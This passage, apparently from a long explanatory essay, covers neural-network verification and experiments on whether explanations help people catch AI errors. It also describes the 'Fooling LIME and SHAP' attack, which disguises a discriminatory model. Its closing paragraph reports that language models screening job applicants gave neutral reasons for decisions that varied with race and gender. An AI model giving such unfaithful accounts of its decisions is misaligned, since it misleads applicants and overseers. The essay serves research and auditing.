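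The 35 failures in the second row turned out to be acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so "clear of conflict" can score worst after a turn even when the intruder is far away. The failure in the last row was a real fault, because the network's advice differed from the lookup table's. Simulations had already shown a discrepancy there, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

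Some of the proofs were slow. One property took 50 hours to prove for a single network.

### How far verification has scaled by 2026

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report much faster results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition*. The organisers set 186 problems, each with a limit of 116 seconds, using the same ten properties and 45 networks. Three tools solved all 186. The property being tested held in 139 problems and failed in 47.

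The competition also included an image classifier with 138 million weights, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. The winning tool proved all 18 properties that the organisers set for the classifier. But each property stated only that the label of one particular image would stay the same if certain pixels changed within set limits. Proving that a network recognises dogs in general would be a much larger task.

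Even these narrow properties often fail or take too long to check. One network in the competition correctly labels 83.5% of a standard set of small photographs. The researchers gave the winning tool up to 1,000 seconds per photograph to prove that no change of up to 2/255 in each pixel value would make the network mislabel it. The tool succeeded for 66.0% of the photographs and ran out of time on 6.6%.

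Work on language models is less advanced. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether GPT-2, a small model from 2019, would predict the same next token after tiny changes to the numbers that represent its input. For one size of change, the method certified 40% of cases. These certificates are also weaker than proofs, because the method relies on a safety margin that the researchers widened until they found no wrong certificates in 450 tests on GPT-2 and a smaller model.

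### Pedestrians, pixels and faulty verifiers

Engineers can easily write "the intruder is directly ahead" as a limit on an angle, but nobody knows how to write "there is a pedestrian ahead" as limits on the values of thousands of pixels, because pedestrians vary in size, clothing and posture. An emergency brake that reacts to a measured distance is therefore much easier to verify than a camera-based planner for a self-driving car.

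One set of problems in the competition gets around this with a network that generates images. It takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and draws a road scene with a vehicle at that distance. Another network estimates the distance from the picture. The tools must prove that the estimate stays close to the true distance for every picture the generator can draw within small ranges of its inputs. The best tools proved this in 8 of 21 problems and found counterexamples in 12. But the proofs apply only to pictures the generator can draw, so if it never draws a lorry lying on its side, they offer no assurance about one on a real road.

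Even for ACAS Xu, each property concerns a single piece of advice. A drone may follow several pieces of advice in a row while the intruder also turns, and none of the ten properties guarantees that the two aircraft will not collide. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with earlier work on the table version of a related system, which had identified situations in which collisions cannot occur. A proof also assumes that the sensors measure the intruder's position correctly.

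The verification software can be wrong too. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic, so Katz and colleagues did not claim its results were strictly guaranteed. In the main part of the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and one did so 94 times. The winner made one such error. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second and made none. Tools can reduce this risk by producing proofs that a separate program can check, and the organisers hope to require such proofs eventually.

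### Can other methods achieve the aims of an explanation?

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that a model's opacity matters less than most people believe. People usually want interpretability as a means to other aims, such as justifying a model's decisions or preventing discrimination. If they treat the lack of an explanation as the problem itself, they may overlook other ways to achieve those aims. Krishnan also considers the concept of interpretability too vague to guide the search for solutions. Her view resembles London's argument that medicine can rely on careful testing, but a proof is stronger evidence than a test because it covers every input in the range.

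The ACAS Xu networks support Krishnan's main point. Katz and colleagues proved that 42 networks never advise a drone "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead, and they did so without explaining any of the networks. An explanation would probably have been less useful, because an engineer who knew roughly what all 300 neurons did could easily miss a fault as narrow as the one in the two-neuron example.

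The 35 harmless failures are less favourable to her argument. A verifier returns an input that breaks the rule without giving the reason, and people still had to decide whether the failures were dangerous. To do that, they needed to know that the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. That is an explanation of the networks' behaviour, even though nobody needs to study individual neurons to find it.

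ACAS Xu is also an unusually easy case because its developers had a table of correct advice and could describe dangerous situations with a few numbers. The researchers who built the pneumonia network had nothing similar. A verifier could have checked whether asthma ever lowered a patient's predicted risk, but only if somebody had thought to check asthma. The readable model revealed faults that nobody had thought of, such as the one with chest pain. Developers can use an explanation to find which properties to check and then use a verifier to check them for every possible patient.

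Preventing discrimination raises the same difficulty. A lender could prove that its model never changes a decision when only the applicant's sex changes. The proof would not rule out discrimination through a proxy, such as the applicant's college, unless somebody suspected that proxy and wrote a property to cover it. Proofs about the model also would not help an applicant whose file contains the wrong address, because the model may be working as intended on false information.

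### What Europe's aviation regulator wants

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants both assurance and explainability, but it describes explainability in fairly modest terms. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says that users, organisations and authorities need enough information to understand a system's purpose, limits, assumptions and outputs, and that how much they need depends on the safety risk and the situation. The paper does not call for an account of a network's internal workings. A remote pilot using a neural ACAS Xu might need to know which intruder the advice concerns and in what conditions the system is unreliable. The developers could provide both without interpreting the network's neurons.

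The agency's demands on assurance are more extensive. Developers must define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that it works safely and reliably within them. Their evidence should cover how they chose and labelled the training data, how they verified the model and tested its robustness, and how they will detect a decline in performance once it is in use. A proof like those for ACAS Xu could provide some of the verification evidence, but it would not show that the developers had chosen the right properties or that the sensors work. EASA also warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, because the person needs training and a realistic way to override the system.

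Most of this is not yet binding. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, covering systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the agency planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA published draft guidance on more automated systems, including ones whose human user may be remote or absent, and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). A drone that follows a network's advice without waiting for a pilot would probably belong in this last group. An explanation during the flight would be of little use because nobody could act on it, so safety would depend almost entirely on evidence the developers had gathered beforehand.

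## Experiments on whether explanations help people catch errors

Engineers could check the ACAS Xu networks without explaining them because they could describe dangerous situations as limits on a few numbers. Doctors and loan officers usually can't do this, and one of the main reasons to give them explanations is to help them notice when a model may be wrong. Researchers have tested this on people for about ten years. Explanations have helped people catch some faults, mostly ones that were easy to recognise or that they had been warned about. In other experiments, explanations made no difference or made people more likely to miss a mistake.

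### A classifier that relied on snow

The best-known positive result comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced an explanation method called LIME. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, for example by hiding parts of a photograph, and runs the model on each. It then fits a weighted sum that approximates the model's outputs on those copies. The parts of the photograph with the largest weights are the explanation.

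Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf was in snow and no husky was. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were right, and the two wrong ones were for a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students then saw the same photographs with explanations that highlighted the snow. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible basis for its predictions rose from 12 to 25.

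Nearly half the students had thought of snow before they saw an explanation, probably because both mistakes pointed to it. There was also no control group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes a later husky-and-wolf test with a control group that saw highlighted images unrelated to the classifier. Every real attribution method in the test helped people more than those images did. Explanations therefore do help people catch this fault, but it is an easy one to catch because snow is visible in the photograph and people already know that it doesn't distinguish a wolf from a husky.

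A less famous experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues went further by measuring whether people could improve a model. A classifier sorted online posts into ones about Christianity and ones about atheism. It was right about 94% of the posts held back for testing but only 57% of websites on the same subjects, because it had learned to rely on things like authors' names. Online workers with no training in machine learning looked at ten posts at a time, along with the words that had most influenced the classifier, and marked the words that should not count. The researchers deleted those words and retrained the classifier. After three rounds, which took about 11 minutes of work in total, the classifier did much better on the websites. The workers could recognise irrelevant words, and the researchers could use the websites to check whether deleting them helped.

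### Overlooking a mistake in a readable model

The wolf classifier's explanation was post hoc. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested a readable model instead and did not find the greater benefit one might expect. In four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of flats with the help of a linear model. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The formula had either two inputs or eight, but the two versions gave the same rounded prediction for almost every flat.

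The two-input version adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, so it prices a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms $700,000 higher than a same-sized flat with one bathroom. Anyone who can see the formula can work out why this price is too high. Yet in the first experiment, people who saw a formula corrected the price of such a flat less than people who did not. The second experiment divided all the prices by ten, in case New York's prices had confused people, and got the same result.

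Participants who saw the two-input version understood the formula well enough to guess the model's predictions better than the other groups. But on ordinary flats, they followed those predictions no more closely than the others did, even though copying the model would have made most people more accurate.

The researchers suspected that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the flat itself. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes about as well as those who didn't. In the fourth, participants who were warned that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms corrected the price more than those who weren't, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference. A designer can therefore prevent the formula from making people worse at correcting mistakes,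 but seeing it did not make them better in any of the four experiments, even though it was a perfectly faithful explanation of the model.

Seeing the formula did help the researchers. They noticed its large weight on bathrooms and used it to design flats that the model would price badly, which they say would have been harder with an opaque model. They were looking for the model's errors, whereas the participants were trying to price a flat. This is one reason to expect readable models to help developers more than people who use them to decide individual cases. The participants were also laypeople earning at most $2.50, so an experienced estate agent might have done better.

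### Faults that nobody has suggested

Developers worry most about faults that they have not thought of, such as the pneumonia network's possible mistake with pregnant women. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations reveal such faults. They built models that relied on a planted signal. In one case, they pasted a hospital's tag onto X-rays of the hands of children who had not reached puberty, and trained a network to judge the age of the bones. They then calculated

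score = P( f(x with tag) = j, given that f(x) ≠ j ),

where f is the network and j is the answer "before puberty". The score is the share of other X-rays that the network moves into that category when somebody adds the tag. The researchers called a network faulty if its score was above 0.85 and normal if it was below 0.1 for every signal they tested.

They also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned a random half about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

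| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only people who had both the warning and the concept scores rejected the faulty model. These scores measure how strongly a model's answer depends on a property someone chose in advance, such as a striped pattern, so they are more useful for testing a particular suspicion than for finding one.

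Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective for people who have not been warned, but their table is slightly more encouraging. Without explanations, people gave the faulty model the same rating as the normal one. With saliency maps or concept scores, they rated it one point lower, even without a warning. A rating of 3 would not stop a company from using the model, but it might make a developer investigate.

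Saliency maps can also raise false alarms. The researchers compared each map with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. Unrelated images score close to 0 on this comparison, and identical ones score 1. For dog photographs with a tag, maps from the faulty model scored between 0.71 and 0.88, depending on the method. Maps from the normal model, which ignored the tag, scored between 0.73 and 0.81. A developer who sees a highlighted tag therefore can't conclude that the model relies on it. The developer could find out without an explanation method, by adding the tag to other photographs and counting how many answers change. But someone has to suspect the tag first, and none of the saliency methods reliably revealed a less visible signal, a blurred background.

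*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argued that some methods may be effective after all, and proposed a way to compare how well kinds of explanation separate faulty models from normal ones when the signal is unknown. But a measurable difference between explanations is only useful if somebody notices it. Techniques for detecting bias often depend on people too. *Mask of Truth*, a study of medical images, notes that they often look for a single type of bias, which people must already know about.

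### Clinicians and a biased diagnosis

Experts might do better than online participants, since they know which evidence ought to matter. In a study published in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. According to *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (Malcom and Smith), an article from the university, the clinicians read real cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. An AI model gave its own ratings. About half the clinicians also saw a heat map of the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had relied on.

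Some of the models were reasonably accurate, but the researchers had deliberately biased others. One gave a high chance of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heat map highlighted signs of low bone density, which is common at that age but is not evidence of pneumonia. The Hospitalist, which gives results for clinicians with and without heat maps, reports that clinicians on their own were right 73% of the time.

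| Model | Change in accuracy without heat map | Change in accuracy with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With a biased model, the clinicians gave about 11 fewer correct answers per 100 judgements, and adding heat maps recovered only about two of them. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the maps to make it obvious that the model was using only irrelevant parts of the X-ray, and had expected clinicians to stop relying on it.

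One plausible reason the explanations did not help is Rudin's objection that such maps show only which parts of an image a model used. A doctor who sees a highlighted rib has to guess that the model is responding to bone density, using it to estimate age, and treating age as proof of pneumonia. The clinicians also saw only a few cases each, and some patients over 80 really do have pneumonia. The fault is much easier to see in a large set of records. A hospital that compared the model's false diagnoses of pneumonia in patients aged 75 to 79 and 80 to 84 would find a sudden jump. The study was an online survey, so clinicians might be more careful with real patients, but they would probably have less time.

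### Giving a discriminatory model an innocent explanation

In these experiments, nobody had tampered with the explanations. A company that wants to hide discrimination could do so, as Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, demonstrated. SHAP is popular software that estimates Shapley values. Like LIME, it works by running the model on artificial inputs. Both methods look for a simple weighted sum g that minimises

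Σ π(x′) [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g),

where f is the model, each x′ is an altered copy of the real case, π gives more importance to copies that resemble the original, and Ω penalises complicated explanations. Nothing in the formula requires the copies to be realistic. LIME adds random noise to every fact about a person, which can give somebody 2.6 children. SHAP replaces some of the facts with typical values from elsewhere in the data, which may not fit with the rest.

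Slack and colleagues trained a second model to recognise such artificial cases, and combined it with two decision rules:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks real, and ψ(x) otherwise.

Here f is a discriminatory rule and ψ is one that does not discriminate. If the detector works, decisions about real people always come from f, while the explanation software mostly receives outputs from ψ.

Suppose a lender approves men and refuses women, but also has an innocent rule that refuses anyone whose repayments would exceed 30% of their income. A woman with two children applies, and her repayments would be 35% of her income.

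| Application | Sex | Repayments | Children | Rule applied | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Woman | 35% | 2 | Discriminatory | Refuse |
| Artificial | Woman | 24% | 2.6 | Innocent | Approve |
| Artificial | Man | 24% | 1.3 | Innocent | Approve |
| Artificial | Woman | 38% | 1.3 | Innocent | Refuse |
| Artificial | Man | 38% | 2.6 | Innocent | Refuse |
| Auditor's test | Man | 35% | 2 | Discriminatory | Approve |

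In the four artificial applications, the decision depends only on repayments. The explanation therefore gives sex a weight of zero, and the applicant is told that her repayments were too high. The auditor's test in the last row reveals the discrimination because it changes only her sex, so the application still looks real and gets the discriminatory rule.

Slack and colleagues disguised a rule that used only race and tested it on records of 6,172 defendants from the COMPAS data. In one example, the explanation method LIME gave race a weight of −0.42 before the disguise and zero after it, while the weight of a made-up, irrelevant feature went from zero to 0.42. The made-up feature ranked first for every defendant in the test set, even though the disguised model made the same decisions as the racist rule.

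The attack worked less well on SHAP, though it still moved race out of first place for 84% of the defendants. The disguised model agreed with the racist rule in 91% of cases. SHAP's attributions must add up to the difference between the actual output and an average one, so the cause is harder to hide completely. The attack also depends on how well the detector recognises artificial cases, so making those cases more realistic would weaken it. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence for both methods.

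The model rated every Black defendant as high risk and everyone else as low risk, so an auditor could have caught it without any explanation by counting its decisions for each group. Attributions are therefore poor evidence that a model is fair when the company that owns it has something to hide. An auditor should at least compare outcomes between groups in real records, and change one fact at a time in realistic cases to see whether the decision changes.

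### Reviews from 2025 and 2026

Recent reviews cover many more experiments and confirm that explanations add little on average. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined results from 27 articles. People given AI advice with explanations did better than people with no help, but only slightly better than people given AI advice alone, a comparison that covered 7,706 participants. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true effect may be even smaller. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

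Medical studies are similarly mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found 13 studies of whether explanations improved clinicians' performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of the studies it reviewed, or 16%, as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with both predictions and saliency maps. Adding the maps led to about seven more correct readings out of 875, a difference that was not statistically significant.

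Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of whether people catch errors. Suppose an AI model is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases. Without explanations, its users accept 80 of the right answers and overrule 6 of the 10 wrong ones, so they get 86 cases right. With explanations, they trust the model more, accepting 87 of the right answers but overruling only 2 of the wrong ones. They now get 89 cases right, although they catch only a third as many errors.

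*AI Knows Best?* (2025) found much the same pattern among people who used AI to help them judge tutors' responses to students. Novices followed the AI more than experts did, which made them more accurate overall but led them into errors when the AI was wrong. Some studies with positive results cannot detect this problem. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example, included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct.

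People can also trust AI too little. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and computers answering questions together, cites a systematic review that found this more common than trusting it too much. If so, explanations that make people more trusting may help overall, as long as the model is usually right and its errors are not too harmful.

Explanations may help more when people are also told the correct answer after each case. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 74 studies from an earlier review. That review had found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone, and that explanations did not change this. But only 10 of the 74 studies had given participants this feedback. With explanations but no feedback, people working with AI did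 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone, while with both they did 0.30 standard deviations better.

This makes sense, because people who see the right answers can learn which explanations tend to accompany mistakes. However, the positive estimate comes from only 24 results, and its margin of error includes zero. None of the 74 studies assigned feedback at random, so the tasks with feedback may have been better suited to working with AI. Feedback must also cover the right cases. In the first experiment on flats, people saw the true prices of ten flats before the test and still missed the mistake about bathrooms. In many real jobs, feedback comes late or never. A lender, for instance, doesn't find out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan.

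### From a suspicion to a test

The clinicians' results suggest that knowing the subject is not enough to catch a model's errors. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, qualified radiographers were not significantly more accurate than students, although they did slightly better whether the AI was right or wrong. Explanations may still help experts in another way. In two experiments in *Knowing (not) to know*, experts could hand individual predictions over to an AI. Those who had first seen explanations of how it worked became better at judging their own accuracy, which should help them decide when to overrule it.

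Whether explanations help people catch errors probably depends on whether they are judging a model or a case. The graduate students had to say how the wolf classifier worked, and the online workers had to find words that their model should ignore. The study of 120 people who saw explanations of a self-driving car also asked about the system, and the explanations corrected many of their mistaken beliefs. The clinicians, however, had to diagnose a patient, and the people pricing flats had to estimate a price. Someone who has to decide a case in a few minutes has little time to investigate the model as well.

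This suggests that developers and auditors should examine explanations before a model is used, and pass on what they learn in a simpler form. If a developer had noticed that the pneumonia model's heat maps often highlighted bones, she could have compared its errors in patients above and below 80. She could then have repaired the model, or at least added a warning that it was unreliable for older patients. The experiment with unusual flats suggests that such a warning would help a busy clinician more than a heat map. No one appears to have compared this whole procedure with a careful search for errors without explanations, so the search alone might work as well.

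More time or expertise won't help people catch an error if the explanation leaves out the real cause of the decision. The language models that screened job applicants gave neutral reasons for decisions that varied with race and gender, and researchers exposed the bias by changing the names on the résumés. Software such as Arcuschin and colleagues' can now automate part of this work, so a person doesn't have to think of each bias first, but it can test only the influences that a language model suggests.
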